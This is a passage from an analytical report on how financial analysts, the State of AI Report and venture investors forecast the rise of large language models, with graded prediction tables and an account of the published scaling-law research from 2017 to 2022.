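The third row is the strangest, because analysts made the estimate after the quarter had ended. The last row is the most informative. By November 2023, everyone in the business knew about LLMs, Nvidia had beaten expectations by huge margins, and its shares had risen more than 230% since the start of the year, but the consensus forecast for the following year was still $46 billion too low.

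One explanation is that analysts follow management's guidance, and management also underestimated sales. Fortune (2024) calculated that since the quarter to April 2023 Nvidia's revenue had exceeded the midpoint of its own three-month forecast by 13% on average, more than twice the usual margin of the past decade. Companies tend to forecast low because investors punish a shortfall, but the ten-year average already reflects that habit.

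Analysts may also be cautious because an analyst who is wrong with a forecast far above the consensus has to explain it to clients alone. The forecasts in the table were all too low, whereas random errors would have made some too high. This suggests that analysts were raising their estimates gradually towards a number they could have reached sooner. But a high forecast was hard to make in early 2023, when Nvidia's sales were falling and anyone who foresaw the demand for chips would also have had to guess how many Nvidia could get made.

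These analysts did not strictly have money at stake, because their banks earn commissions whether or not an estimate holds. Investors did, but they did no better in May 2023. Nvidia's shares jumped 15% in after-hours trading on the announcement, so the price had not already allowed for $11 billion.

By May 2023 these forecasters could already use large language models and had only to estimate what the technology would mean for one company's sales in the next three months. A market researcher in 2020 forecasting spending in 2024 had a much harder job, so missing by half looks more forgivable.

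Analysts were still underestimating Nvidia in 2024. In March of that year, their estimates of its data-centre revenue for fiscal 2026 ranged from $95.8 billion to $182.6 billion. Actual revenue was about $194 billion.

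## The scored predictions of the State of AI Report

Most of the forecasters discussed so far publish no full record of how their earlier forecasts turned out. The State of AI Report, a free slide deck published every year since 2018, is an exception. Nathan Benaich, who runs the venture firm Air Street Capital, wrote it with Ian Hogarth, an angel investor, until 2022 and has written it alone since then.

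Each edition ends with six to ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. State of AI Report (2026) defines three grades. A hit came true, a miss did not, and a partial was right in direction but did not meet a specific condition, for example by approaching a threshold without crossing it.

### Predictions about language models

None of the eight predictions in *State of AI* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2018) was about language models. One was that a major research institution would stop publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns. Benaich and Hogarth later counted this as correct, partly because OpenAI had held back GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. That grade was generous, since OpenAI's stated worry was misuse, such as spam and fake news, rather than geopolitics.

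The table covers the later predictions, up to the 2024 edition, about language models or the companies that make them. The authors' grades come from the online scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). The last column gives stricter grades on the same three-grade scale, based on each prediction's original wording and twelve-month window.

| Edition | Prediction | Authors' grade | Stricter grade |
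|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | New start-ups using recent advances in language research raise over $100 million | Hit | Partial: the money went mostly to older firms |
| 2020 | Language models keep growing, and one reaches ten trillion parameters | Hit | Miss |
| 2021 | Anthropic publishes work on a par with GPT or AlphaGo and becomes a "third pole" of research | Miss | Miss |
| 2021 | A well-funded new company pursues general AI through one sector, such as developer tools | Hit | Hit: Adept |
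| 2022 | A leading language model trains on ten times as much data as DeepMind's Chinchilla | Hit | Partial: about nine times, on unofficial figures |
| 2022 | Nvidia announces a strategic relationship with a company pursuing general AI | Partial | Hit: it invested in several |
| 2022 | A technology giant invests over $1 billion in a company such as OpenAI | Hit | Hit: Microsoft, January 2023 |
| 2022 | A site such as Reddit reaches a paid deal with an AI start-up over training data | Hit | Partial: the seller was Shutterstock, an image library |
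| 2023 | A group spends over $1 billion training one model | Miss | Miss |
| 2023 | US or UK regulators investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI | Hit | Hit |
| 2023 | A large AI company buys a maker of chips for running models | Hit | Miss: nobody did |
| 2024 | An open model beats OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests | Hit | Hit: DeepSeek-R1 |
| 2024 | AI labs change how they collect data once lawsuits reach trial | Hit | Partial: a settlement over past copying, and more licences |
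| 2024 | A foreign state puts over $10 billion into a US lab, triggering a security review | Partial | Miss: no such investment |
| 2024 | A conference or workshop accepts a paper written by an AI system | Hit | Hit: a workshop did |

With half credit for partials, these fifteen predictions score 80% on the report's own grades and 53% on the stricter ones. Seven grades go down and one goes up. Another reader would probably grade two or three predictions differently, but that seems very unlikely to close the gap.

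The 2019 prediction was broadly right but weak in its details. *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2020) listed eleven companies that had raised about $720 million in total, far more than the threshold. But more than half of that went to Gong and ASAPP, which were already at least five years old, and Gong's $200 million round came after the twelve months had ended. Hogarth had invested in two of the other companies, Chorus.ai and ComplyAdvantage, but the remaining nine raised $625 million, so his investments did not affect the result.

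The best prediction in the table is probably the one about o1. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, a month before the prediction, and many people expected its lead to last. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published R1 in January 2025. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 beat o1 on two mathematics tests and a programming test, each by less than a percentage point, and lost on some others. Those three wins are enough to meet the prediction's wording, "a range of" tests.

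### The ten-trillion-parameter model

The first prediction on Hogarth and Benaich's October 2020 list was that the race to build larger language models would continue and produce "the first 10 trillion parameter model", 57 times the size of GPT-3. A year later, they graded it "Yes" in *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021).

The report's evidence was that Microsoft had shown it could train models with up to 32 trillion parameters. Microsoft had built software that spread a model across different kinds of computer memory, and had shown that a network of that size would fit and could run through training steps. It had not trained one long enough to write anything useful. The scorecard acknowledged that it was "unclear" whether these models could learn better than existing ones.

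The next edition of the *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2022) makes the grade look worse. The largest model on its timeline of large language models released since GPT-3 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, about 5% of the predicted size.

The prediction's wording also changed. The 2021 scorecard dropped the phrase about language models and required a "dense" model, one that uses all its parameters for every word. Sparse models use only some of their parameters at a time, so enlarging them takes much less computation. The change excluded the best evidence for the prediction, a sparse model with ten trillion parameters that researchers at Alibaba described on 8 October 2021, a week after the deadline.

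The 2020 deck also contained figures that cast doubt on the prediction of a ten-trillion-parameter model. Its rule of thumb of about a dollar of training cost per 1,000 parameters implies a cost of $10 billion. It also quoted an expert estimate of $10 million for GPT-3, which implies about $570 million if cost rises in proportion to size. Even GPT-4 cost far less than either figure, at somewhat over $100 million, and Benaich graded the 2023 prediction of a $1 billion training run as a miss.

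Developers instead turned to more training data. DeepMind found that existing models had been trained on too little text for their size, and its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla outperformed a model four times as large after training on 4.6 times as much data. Hogarth and Benaich noticed, and predicted in 2022 that a leading model would show that the amount of data matters more than the number of parameters. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on about 13 trillion word pieces, compared with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. But leaked accounts also gave GPT-4 about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, so it can't show which mattered more.

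### What the lists did not foresee

The five editions before ChatGPT contain 39 predictions. None mentions a chatbot, use of language models by the general public, or revenue from them. Each list covers twelve months, so ChatGPT's launch fell within the period of only the 2022 list, published seven weeks earlier.

That list was most accurate about investment. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in January 2023, which press reports put at $10 billion, was well above the predicted $1 billion. The prediction had a precedent in Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019, but many investors were cutting back in late 2022. Still, an investment is a bet on future revenue, and the State of AI Report included no estimate of what customers would pay.

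The list's only prediction about uptake was that tools that generate sound would attract over 100,000 developers by September 2023. Hogarth and Benaich counted it as correct because two companies each claimed more than a million users, although the prediction was about developers.

The 2022 deck did describe the method that made ChatGPT work. Hogarth and Benaich explained how OpenAI had people rank GPT-3's answers, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used it to adjust GPT-3. This took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, plus 20,000 hours of human work, and customers on average preferred the adjusted model. The slide also described a better product, but it was in the safety section, under the heading of aligning models with human values, where readers interested in business news would not have looked.

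The 2020 State of AI Report included a slide concluding that small models could "trump" large ones for dialogue. Its example was a 59-megabyte model from PolyAI, a London company, which chose the right reply from 100 candidates 68% of the time, compared with 24% for Google's 1.3-gigabyte BERT. The deck disclosed at the end that Benaich and his fund owned shares in PolyAI. The comparison was fair for the scripted customer-service bots of the time, but it favoured small models, whereas ChatGPT was built on a large one.

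In Air Street Press' *State of AI newsletter November 2022* (2022), Benaich wrote that the enthusiasm and hype around generative AI were "in fifth gear". Much of that excitement was about image generators.

### The hit rates

State of AI Report gives the grade of every prediction, so anyone can recompute the totals.

| Edition | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
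| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The differences between years mean little, because one prediction in a list of eight changes the rate by more than twelve points. Applying the stricter grades to the fifteen language-model predictions, and leaving the other 54 grades unchanged, lowers the overall rate from 57% to 51%.

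The scorecard also sorts predictions by topic. With related topics merged, the half-credit score is 64% for research (18 predictions), 61% for companies, products and media (18), and 56% for policy, geopolitics and safety (18). It is only 42% for investment and chips (12), and most of the chip predictions were really about takeovers, partnerships or share prices. The low score on deals is a little surprising, since professional investors made the predictions. State of AI Report attributes it to predictions that were too specific about transactions, such as a wave of chip-company mergers that never happened. With so few predictions, chance could also explain much of the gap.

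### What the design allows

The State of AI Report commits to specific events a year ahead and publishes its misses, which is much better practice than Gartner's or Forrester's. The criticisms of its grades made here are possible only because it published the wording and the evidence. Even so, a rate of 57% is weak evidence of how good the forecasts were.

The authors choose their own questions, so their success rate depends on how hard those questions are. State of AI Report argues that most of its predictions are about unlikely events, so getting half of them right is a good result. The o1 prediction was about an unlikely event, but other correct predictions were that little would change. The 2019 list predicted that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, and the leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million. Later lists correctly predicted that global AI governance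 would make limited progress and that Nvidia's rivals would fail to weaken its position. Each of these counts as much toward the success rate as the prediction that DeepSeek fulfilled.

If the State of AI Report had given probabilities, such as 95% for the self-driving prediction and 15% for the ten-trillion-parameter model, readers could have seen which predictions were made with confidence and checked whether those rated 80% likely came true about eight times in ten.

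The authors grade their own predictions, which seems to have made them lenient, and not only about language models. In 2021 they predicted that an image-recognition model would match the record of 90.88% accuracy with a tenth of the parameters. They counted this as correct, although the model they credited scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, missing both targets. They also gave full marks to a 2023 prediction that an AI-generated song would enter the American top ten or Spotify's yearly hits, citing one song that predated the prediction and another that reached number 27 in Germany.

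State of AI Report has edited the wording of predictions after publication, although it says it never does. Besides the added "dense", the 2024 deck changed the 2023 prediction that a large AI company would buy a chip maker to "acquires or builds". The online scorecard shows the broader wording, with a note about the change. State of AI Report then counted the prediction as a hit because cloud companies were designing their own chips, as Google had been doing for years.

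The twelve-month limit has the opposite effect, because it counts predictions that come true later as misses. The 2018 State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become part of the trade war between the US and China, which happened by 2022. The 2022 edition regraded five old misses, four as "Yes" and one as "Sort of", but the official totals still count all five as misses.

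The clearest case is the 2021 prediction that Anthropic would join the leaders. It missed its deadline, but *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the frontier as "a three-lab race between Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google", and over five years the prediction may be the most valuable on any of the lists. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic, as the 2021 deck disclosed. An investor has reasons to be optimistic about a company and also knows more about it than most people, and one correct prediction isn't enough to tell whether it came from optimism or knowledge.

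Disclosure of conflicts of interest has become less specific. The 2020 deck named the relevant companies for both authors. The 2022 deck named Hogarth's but referred readers to a web page for Benaich's. By 2025, Benaich acknowledged having conflicts without specifying them, according to *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025).

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

Benaich graded the 2025 predictions as two hits, five partials and three misses, the fewest full hits of any year. One correct prediction was that a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs on a major leaderboard. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, reached first place in July 2026 on a ranking of models that build web pages, though not on the overall rankings. The other was that a major lab would return to releasing its models openly to please the US administration.

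Several predictions received only partial marks because each combined two predictions in one sentence. For example, opposition to data centres became a campaign issue, but Benaich had also predicted that it would sway the November 2026 elections, and he published the grades before anyone had voted.

Benaich arguably graded the science prediction too strictly. The prediction was that AI agents would make a meaningful discovery from start to finish, and Benaich gave it a partial grade because people disagreed about how significant the candidate discoveries were. But Benaich also reports nine solutions to open mathematical problems, four of which AI found without human collaboration. These solutions satisfy the prediction unless it requires an experiment, and its wording lists an experiment as one of the steps.

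The 2026 edition makes nine predictions for 2027. Some are easy to check, such as a Visa or Mastercard rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents. Another, that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research given equal time and computing power, could at least be tested. The last reads, in full, "AGI 2027," with no threshold for what counts as AGI. The 2022 edition defined AGI as a machine that matches and then exceeds people at all economically valuable tasks, but people could easily disagree about whether a system meets that definition.

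None of the nine predictions is about revenue, although Benaich reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer.

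## What venture investors wrote and what they funded

Few venture investors grade their predictions as Benaich does. Most publish an essay when a subject excites them and seldom go back to check it. But unlike analysts and consultants, they also invest in particular companies on particular dates, so it is possible to compare what they wrote about language models with what they funded.

### The chatbots of 2016

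Investors had already bet on conversational software once. In April 2016 Facebook opened its messaging app, Messenger, to "bots", programs that chat with customers inside the app. *Facebook Bets Big on Bots with Messenger Platform*, from Harvard's D3, quotes the pitch to developers: "build just one bot" and reach Messenger's 900 million monthly users, none of whom would need to download another app. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that people would never have to phone 1-800-FLOWERS, an American florist, again. A few months earlier, the office messaging company Slack had launched an $80 million fund with several venture firms, partly to back bots. *The Chatbot Revolution Is on Hold* (The Ringer, 2017) recalled a headline suggesting that the Messenger bot store could be the most important launch since Apple's App Store.

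That comparison explains much of the enthusiasm, since early app makers had become rich and investors hoped the same would happen in messaging. Some were more careful. Tunguz (2016), a venture investor writing within days of the launch, mostly asked questions, such as who would supply the infrastructure for bots and how they would make money.

The bots were the scripted kind that Gartner's clients were buying, and they could do very little. A Fortune (2016) columnist complained that Poncho, a weather bot, couldn't work out its user's location from a pin on a map. The columnist predicted a swift backlash, after which bots would quietly improve until they could give directions and order cars, all in one place. The prediction gave no dates, but it has proved more accurate than most professional forecasts from that year.

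The backlash against chatbots came quickly. Fred Wilson's firm had invested in Kik, a messaging app with its own bot platform. Developers built more than 20,000 bots on the platform in its first four months, but Wilson, to his credit, admitted in AVC's *Checking In On Chat Bots* that it would be hard to name a very popular one on any service. By April 2017 Opus Research was placing chatbots at the entrance to a "valley of despair". That September Kik raised nearly $100 million by selling its own cryptocurrency.

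Investors disagreed about what had gone wrong. Slow Ventures, another venture firm, blamed distribution, arguing that Facebook had locked Messenger down so tightly that bots had no good way to reach new users. On this view, better language technology would not have helped much. ChatGPT's success suggests that it would have, since ChatGPT could answer nearly anything and found a mass audience within weeks with only a website and no messaging platform behind it. Slow Ventures may still have been right that a mediocre bot needed Messenger to find customers.

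Investors in 2016 were right about the interface but roughly six years early on the technology. They identified conversation with machines as a business, which most analysts did not, although nothing in the boom depended on a model that learned from ordinary text.

### Outlooks from 2017 to 2022

Mary Meeker's *Internet Trends*, then the most widely read slide deck in the venture business, covered language technology mainly in the form of speech. The 2017 edition showed Google's speech recognition reaching 95% accuracy, about human level. This was a milestone, but recognising words is a different task from replying sensibly. Meeker's yearly decks ended in 2019, so none appeared between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Her next large deck, in May 2025, was 340 pages long and entirely about AI.

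The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote about AI more as a business than as a technology. In *The New Business of AI* (2020), Martin Casado and Matt Bornstein warned that AI start-ups kept only 50% to 60% of revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, compared with 60% to 80% or more for ordinary software. They blamed computing costs and the human labour needed to handle each new customer's unusual data. Their warning about computing costs applies well to later language-model companies, but the one about custom work applies less well because one large model can serve millions of customers without separate training for each.

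ARK Invest, which mostly buys listed shares, came closest to foreseeing the importance of language models. Its *Big Ideas 2021* called 2020 a breakthrough year for conversational AI and forecast that language would need about ten times as much computing power as computer vision. That was a good forecast of where demand for chips would come from. But in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, ARK's flagship fund sold the last of its shares in Nvidia. ARK's founder, Cathie Wood, later argued that the shares had become too expensive. That view is defensible, but the fund missed most of the gains from the demand ARK had predicted.

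### Sequoia's timetable

On 19 September 2022, ten weeks before ChatGPT was released, the venture firm Sequoia Capital published *Generative AI*, an essay by two of its partners, Sonya Huang and Pat Grady, who used GPT-3 to write parts of it. The essay is probably the best-known venture forecast about language models. It divides AI into software that analyses existing data and software that produces something new, and argues that the second kind was about to change every industry that relies on original work.

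Huang and Grady's explanation of the timing was sound. Until about 2015, small models were good enough for tasks such as fraud detection but not for writing. Then the transformer made it practical to train much larger models, and the computing power used in training grew a millionfold between 2015 and 2020. Few people could use these models, because they were expensive to run and often closed to outsiders. By 2022 they were becoming cheaper to run and easier to access, so Huang and Grady expected "killer apps" next. Four days before they published, Gartner had used its AI chart to steer readers towards other technologies.

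Sequoia also published a chart of what models would be able to do by given years. It put a question mark on every date from 2023 on and described everything from 2025 as "just a guess".

| Field | Around 2023 | Around 2025 | Around 2030 | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Good at specialised writing, such as scientific papers | Final drafts better than the average person's | Final drafts better than a professional writer's | 2025 level reached on time or early; 2030 level reached for some short pieces |
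| Code | More languages and more fields | A draft product from a written description | A finished product, better than a full-time developer's | 2025 level reached on time; 2030 level partly reached |
| Images | Mock-ups of products and buildings | Final drafts of the same | Better than professional artists and designers | 2025 level reached in advertising, less clearly in architecture |
| Video, 3D and games | Rough first drafts | Second drafts | Films and games made to order for one person | 2025 level reached on time; 2030 level still open |

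The 2025 date for text looks about right. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) describes the early chatbots as able to write fluent text and summaries but not to avoid fabrication, so a person still had to check a draft before sending it. It describes the reasoning models that followed, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, as fabricating far less. A final draft better than the average person's was therefore plausible by 2025, and two years earlier for a routine letter.

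Whether AI already writes better than professionals depends on how the model is prompted or trained. Earlier research had found that ordinary prompting could not match trained writers at literary fiction. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI with graduates of master's programmes in creative writing, as a stand-in for expert writers, and found that readers preferred the AI's output after the models had further training on books. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also reports that expert-level writing emerges after further training on high-quality books. These tests used short passages in the style of existing authors, which are much easier to write than a good novel. Even so, some of what Sequoia expected around 2030 arrived about five years early.

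Code is the chart's most impressive row. *Vibe Coding* (2026) traces AI coding from autocompletion in the 1990s, through OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot in 2021, to tools of 2024 and 2025 that work on an entire codebase without step-by-step direction. These tools let a person who can't program describe an app and get a working draft, as the chart predicted for 2025. In 2021, Gartner had labeled the effects of AI on code generation as due in 2026 or later. By December 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still had to decide what to build and review the result, so the chart's 2030 prediction isn't fully met. Even so, it already looks too cautious.

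For images, Fortune (2025) described a study by business professors at New York University and Emory University that compared beauty advertisements made by human experts, edited by AI, and made entirely by AI. Consumers found the ads made entirely by AI most appealing. The study provides little evidence about the chart's other example, because a building has to stand up and satisfy planning rules as well as look right.

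The forecast for video went out of date almost immediately, and Sequoia changed it. In the original English text, which the Chinese site Huxiu reprinted on 28 September 2022 as *AI创作,一门万亿美元的大生意?*, Huang and Grady (2022) wrote that video and 3D models were "further behind" and that basic ones would arrive in one to two years. Meta presented a text-to-video model the next day, and Google presented another a week later. Sequoia's own page now describes such models as "coming up the curve quickly", with research groups releasing them "as we speak", so a reader today would think that Sequoia had anticipated them.

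### What Sequoia got wrong

In September 2023 Huang and Grady used Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI’s Act Two* to review their own essay, listing five things they had got wrong and five they had got right. The first mistake they listed was underestimating how fast the technology would improve. They wrote that they had expected to wait "nearly a decade" for code at the level of an intern, Hollywood-quality video and natural-sounding speech, but that the future had already arrived.

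This assessment was too harsh on the code forecast. The chart had forecast draft products by 2025, and an intern's work is roughly draft quality. The assessment was too generous about video, because the leading tool in 2023, Runway, made clips of up to 18 seconds, well short of Hollywood quality. Sequoia had earlier underestimated progress, and now it was announcing progress too early.

The more costly mistakes were about what kind of company would succeed. The 2022 essay predicted that successful products would start as add-ons to existing software and specialise in a field such as design or games, "rather than trying to be everything to everyone". Their makers would rent a large model from another company and improve it with data from their own users. The essay's eight groups of applications didn't include a general assistant. ChatGPT was a general-purpose product with its own website,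 run by the company that had built the model. In 2023 Sequoia acknowledged that the most successful products had come from companies that built both the model and the application, and that user data offered less protection against rivals than it had thought. It had also failed to anticipate the shortage of Nvidia's chips.

An investor could have been right about the technology, the use and the year and still have lost money. Jasper is an example. It sold a tool that used OpenAI's language models to write marketing copy. Huang and Grady had named it as one of the few stand-alone products in the field, and investors valued it at $1.5 billion in October 2022. ChatGPT then offered much of the same service free. The Information reported that Jasper later lowered its revenue projections and cut its own internal valuation.

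On the four tests, the essay passes on naming and does very well on dates. It also ranked the technology high, calling it the start of a "platform shift". It estimated the economic value at trillions of dollars, which is easy to reproduce, since a 10% gain for a billion workers who each earn $30,000 would be worth $3 trillion a year. But the estimate has no date, so nobody can score it.

The essay's description of the present took much less foresight than its predictions, because GPT-3 had been public for more than two years and Copilot was already on sale. Workweek's *AI Arrives* (2022) found many essays like Sequoia's that week, including one by Sarah Guo, an investor about to start her own fund. Guo expected AI assistants for every job function and, after them, "remote digital employees", which is a fair description of the products that AI companies were selling in 2026.

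Huang and Grady kept revising their dates. In January 2026, Sequoia Capital's *2026* told founders that their dreams for 2030 had "just become possible for 2026". It estimated that AI agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes at a time and that this span doubled every seven months. At that rate, reaching an eight-hour day takes four doublings, or 28 months, which gives Sequoia's date of 2028 for agents that can complete a day's work. Eleven months later, the best models were often completing a day's work in software, a lower standard than doing so reliably.

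### Where the money went

CB Insights, which tracks start-up funding, put generative AI at 8% of all AI funding in 2022 and 48% in 2023. It estimated total AI funding in 2023 at about $42.5 billion, 10% less than the year before. Generative AI funding therefore rose from roughly $4 billion to $20 billion, while funding for the rest of AI fell by more than $20 billion. These figures cover image generators as well as language models, and about half of the 2023 amount was Microsoft's reported $10 billion for OpenAI. Without that deal, generative AI's share would have been about a third.

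The same firm counted about $25 billion in funding for blockchain start-ups in 2021, about six times what generative AI received in 2022. Before ChatGPT, venture investors as a group made the same ranking error as Gartner.

Microsoft had moved earlier, investing $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Its reasons became public in 2024, when a US court released an email during the antitrust case against Google. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had written to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates the month before the deal that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead. His examples were mostly about language, including Google's BERT model, which Microsoft had taken six months to reproduce, and sentence completion in Gmail. The email was a better forecast than anything the analyst firms published that year, but it was private. The investment was a small hedge for a company with yearly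 revenue of about $126 billion.

Anj Midha, an investor who helped Anthropic's founders raise money at the start, said that 21 of the 22 venture firms he introduced them to declined to invest. According to Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, most asked what GPT-3 was. The founders had hoped for $500 million and settled for about $100 million. This is Midha's own recollection, and it flatters him, but the list of early backers is consistent with it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long worried about the dangers of AI, led the first round in 2021, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX provided most of the second in 2022.

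Investors who understood the technology could still have had a reason to decline. A normal first investment is a few million dollars, and a fund of $200 million can't sensibly put half its money into one company with no product.

TBPN Digest (2025) offers another explanation, that general-purpose venture firms missed the AI labs because in 2022 they were busy rescuing the fintech and crypto investments they had made in the previous two years. This may be true of companies founded around then, such as the voice-generation firm ElevenLabs. It doesn't explain why they missed OpenAI, which was already seven years old, or Anthropic's first round, which took place in 2021, when money was plentiful.

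Some firms declined to invest in language model companies even after ChatGPT had shown what the technology could do. A guest on The Full Ratchet, a podcast for venture investors, described meeting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when the company was raising money at a valuation of $4 billion, and deciding not to invest. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in its February 2026 funding round, 95 times as much. Later share issues would have diluted an early stake, so the investor's gain would have been smaller than that, but still very large.

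### Whether an investment is a forecast

Buying a stake in a company is only weak evidence that the investor expected it to succeed. Suppose a fund puts $4 million into each of 25 start-ups, and each has a 12% chance of returning 25 times the money and otherwise returns nothing. On average three succeed, and the fund turns $100 million into $300 million, even though its partners would have expected each company individually to fail. So an early investment in a language-model company in 2021 may only mean that the investor thought it had about a 12% chance of success.

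An investor who needs only a small chance of a huge success and still declines apparently thinks the chance is even smaller, unless the price or the cheque size was the obstacle. By this reasoning, the 21 refusals are better evidence than the few acceptances of what venture firms believed about language models in 2021.

Investors' stakes became even less informative once the labs were famous. At least a dozen of OpenAI's venture backers now also own part of Anthropic, according to Powered by AI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead*, though Andreessen Horowitz had backed only OpenAI. Mascarenhas, in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, compares the practice to buying an index fund. Kyle Stanford of the research firm PitchBook, quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* (2026), thinks that large investors are "protecting their ability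 to create returns". An investor who backs both labs is forecasting that the industry will grow, and has no opinion, or at least no public one, about which lab will win.

Another problem with the essays is that their authors profit if readers believe them. Huang and Grady were open about this in 2022. They said Sequoia had already invested in the field, without naming the companies, and ended by inviting founders to get in touch. Such an essay is partly an advertisement to founders, and its optimism helps the firm whether or not the predicted dates turn out to be right.

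Disclosure has not improved since. The January 2026 essay lists eight start-ups whose AI agents supposedly work like a human specialist, including Harvey in law, OpenEvidence in medicine and Harmonic in mathematics. It doesn't mention that Sequoia had invested in most if not all of them. It does thank OpenAI and Anthropic staff for reading drafts, which suggests both good information and an interest in the outcome.

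Sequoia's optimism about AI has to be weighed against its praise for FTX. In the week of the 2022 essay, its website carried a long, admiring profile of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Sequoia had invested more than $210 million in the company. A startup founder reading both pieces that September would have had no obvious way to tell which to believe. FTX collapsed in November, Sequoia wrote its stake down to zero, and the profile disappeared from the site.

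## The public evidence on language models, 2017 to 2022

Kevin Scott's worried email about Google's lead in language was private, but much of the research behind it was public. Between 2017 and 2022, the companies building language models published many of their main results in papers that anyone could read for free. The most useful for forecasting were *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), by researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), mostly by researchers at OpenAI. Both measured how models improve as they grow.

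### What an outsider could read

| Date | What appeared | What was new | What it implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google's transformer paper | A network that reads all the words of a passage at once | Developers could spread training over many chips and build much larger models |
| December 2017 | Hestness and colleagues' measurements | Error fell along a smooth curve as training data grew | Developers could estimate how good a larger model would be before building it |
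| 2018 | OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT | Models that learned from raw text first and a particular task afterwards | One large model could do the work of many small ones |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | A model that attempted several tasks without any training on them | Skills could come as a by-product of predicting text |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws | Formulas linking error to model size, data and computing power | Larger models would go on improving, by an amount anyone could calculate |
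| May 2020 | GPT-3 | A model that picked up new tasks from a few examples in the request | The curve still held for a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 |
| June 2021 | GitHub Copilot | A language model inside a tool for everyday work | Professionals might use such models, and pay for them |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | Better results from the same computing power, by using more text | Good models could be smaller and cheaper to run |

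The transformer paper was mainly about translation, so an analyst who read it in 2017 could reasonably have classed it as translation research. Earlier networks processed sentences one word at a time. Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies for investors, notes that removing this sequential processing let developers train on whole sequences in parallel, which later proved essential for scaling.

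Hestness and colleagues trained models on subsets of large datasets, each subset about twice the size of the last. For each subset, they searched for the model size that worked best and recorded the model's error on examples not used in training. The experiments covered translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and took about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips. In each field the error followed a power law, meaning that every tenfold increase in data cut the error by about the same percentage. Two quite different designs of language network improved at almost exactly the same rate. They concluded that "simply scaling your training data set and models is likely to predictably improve" accuracy.

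But a forecaster who compared the four fields in 2017 would probably not have bet on language models. In the paper's results, ten times more data roughly halved the errors in speech and image recognition, but cut the error of a word-predicting model by only 14%. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the fields measure error differently, but Hestness and colleagues also warned that language models would need far more data to improve much.

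Language models grew much larger over the next three years. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), BERT's success set off a "gold rush" to build ever larger ones. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits it with showing that one language model might handle many tasks without any updating. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives an unusually clean view of the effect of size alone, because OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on the same 300 billion word pieces each.

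These results soon reached people who don't read technical papers. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (February 2021), a workshop report, recorded that several participants expected the trend to continue for models much larger than GPT-3. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (March 2021), which Stanford University publishes for policymakers and the public, showed that average accuracy on 42 tests rose with model size. It also said that GPT-3 could do tasks nobody had trained it for, which GPT-2 mostly could not, and that GPT-3 beat specialised models on some tests but not all.

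### The scaling law

Developers score a language model by the probability it gave to each word piece that actually came next. The penalty for each piece is the natural logarithm of one divided by that probability. If the next word was "tea", the penalty is 0.69 for a model that gave it a probability of 50% and 2.30 for a model that gave it 10%. The average penalty over a large amount of unseen text is called the loss, which is the "prediction error" in the scaling laws.

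Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that one formula fitted their losses:

L = (88 trillion ÷ N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, and N is the number of parameters. The formula assumes that the model has plenty of text and trains on it for long enough. The constant, 88 trillion, depends on how the developer splits words into pieces and has no deeper meaning. The exponent, 0.076, determines how fast the loss falls as N grows. Multiplying N by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a reduction of about 16% whatever the starting size.

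| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Typical probability given to the actual next piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion (GPT-2's size) | 2.30 | 10% |
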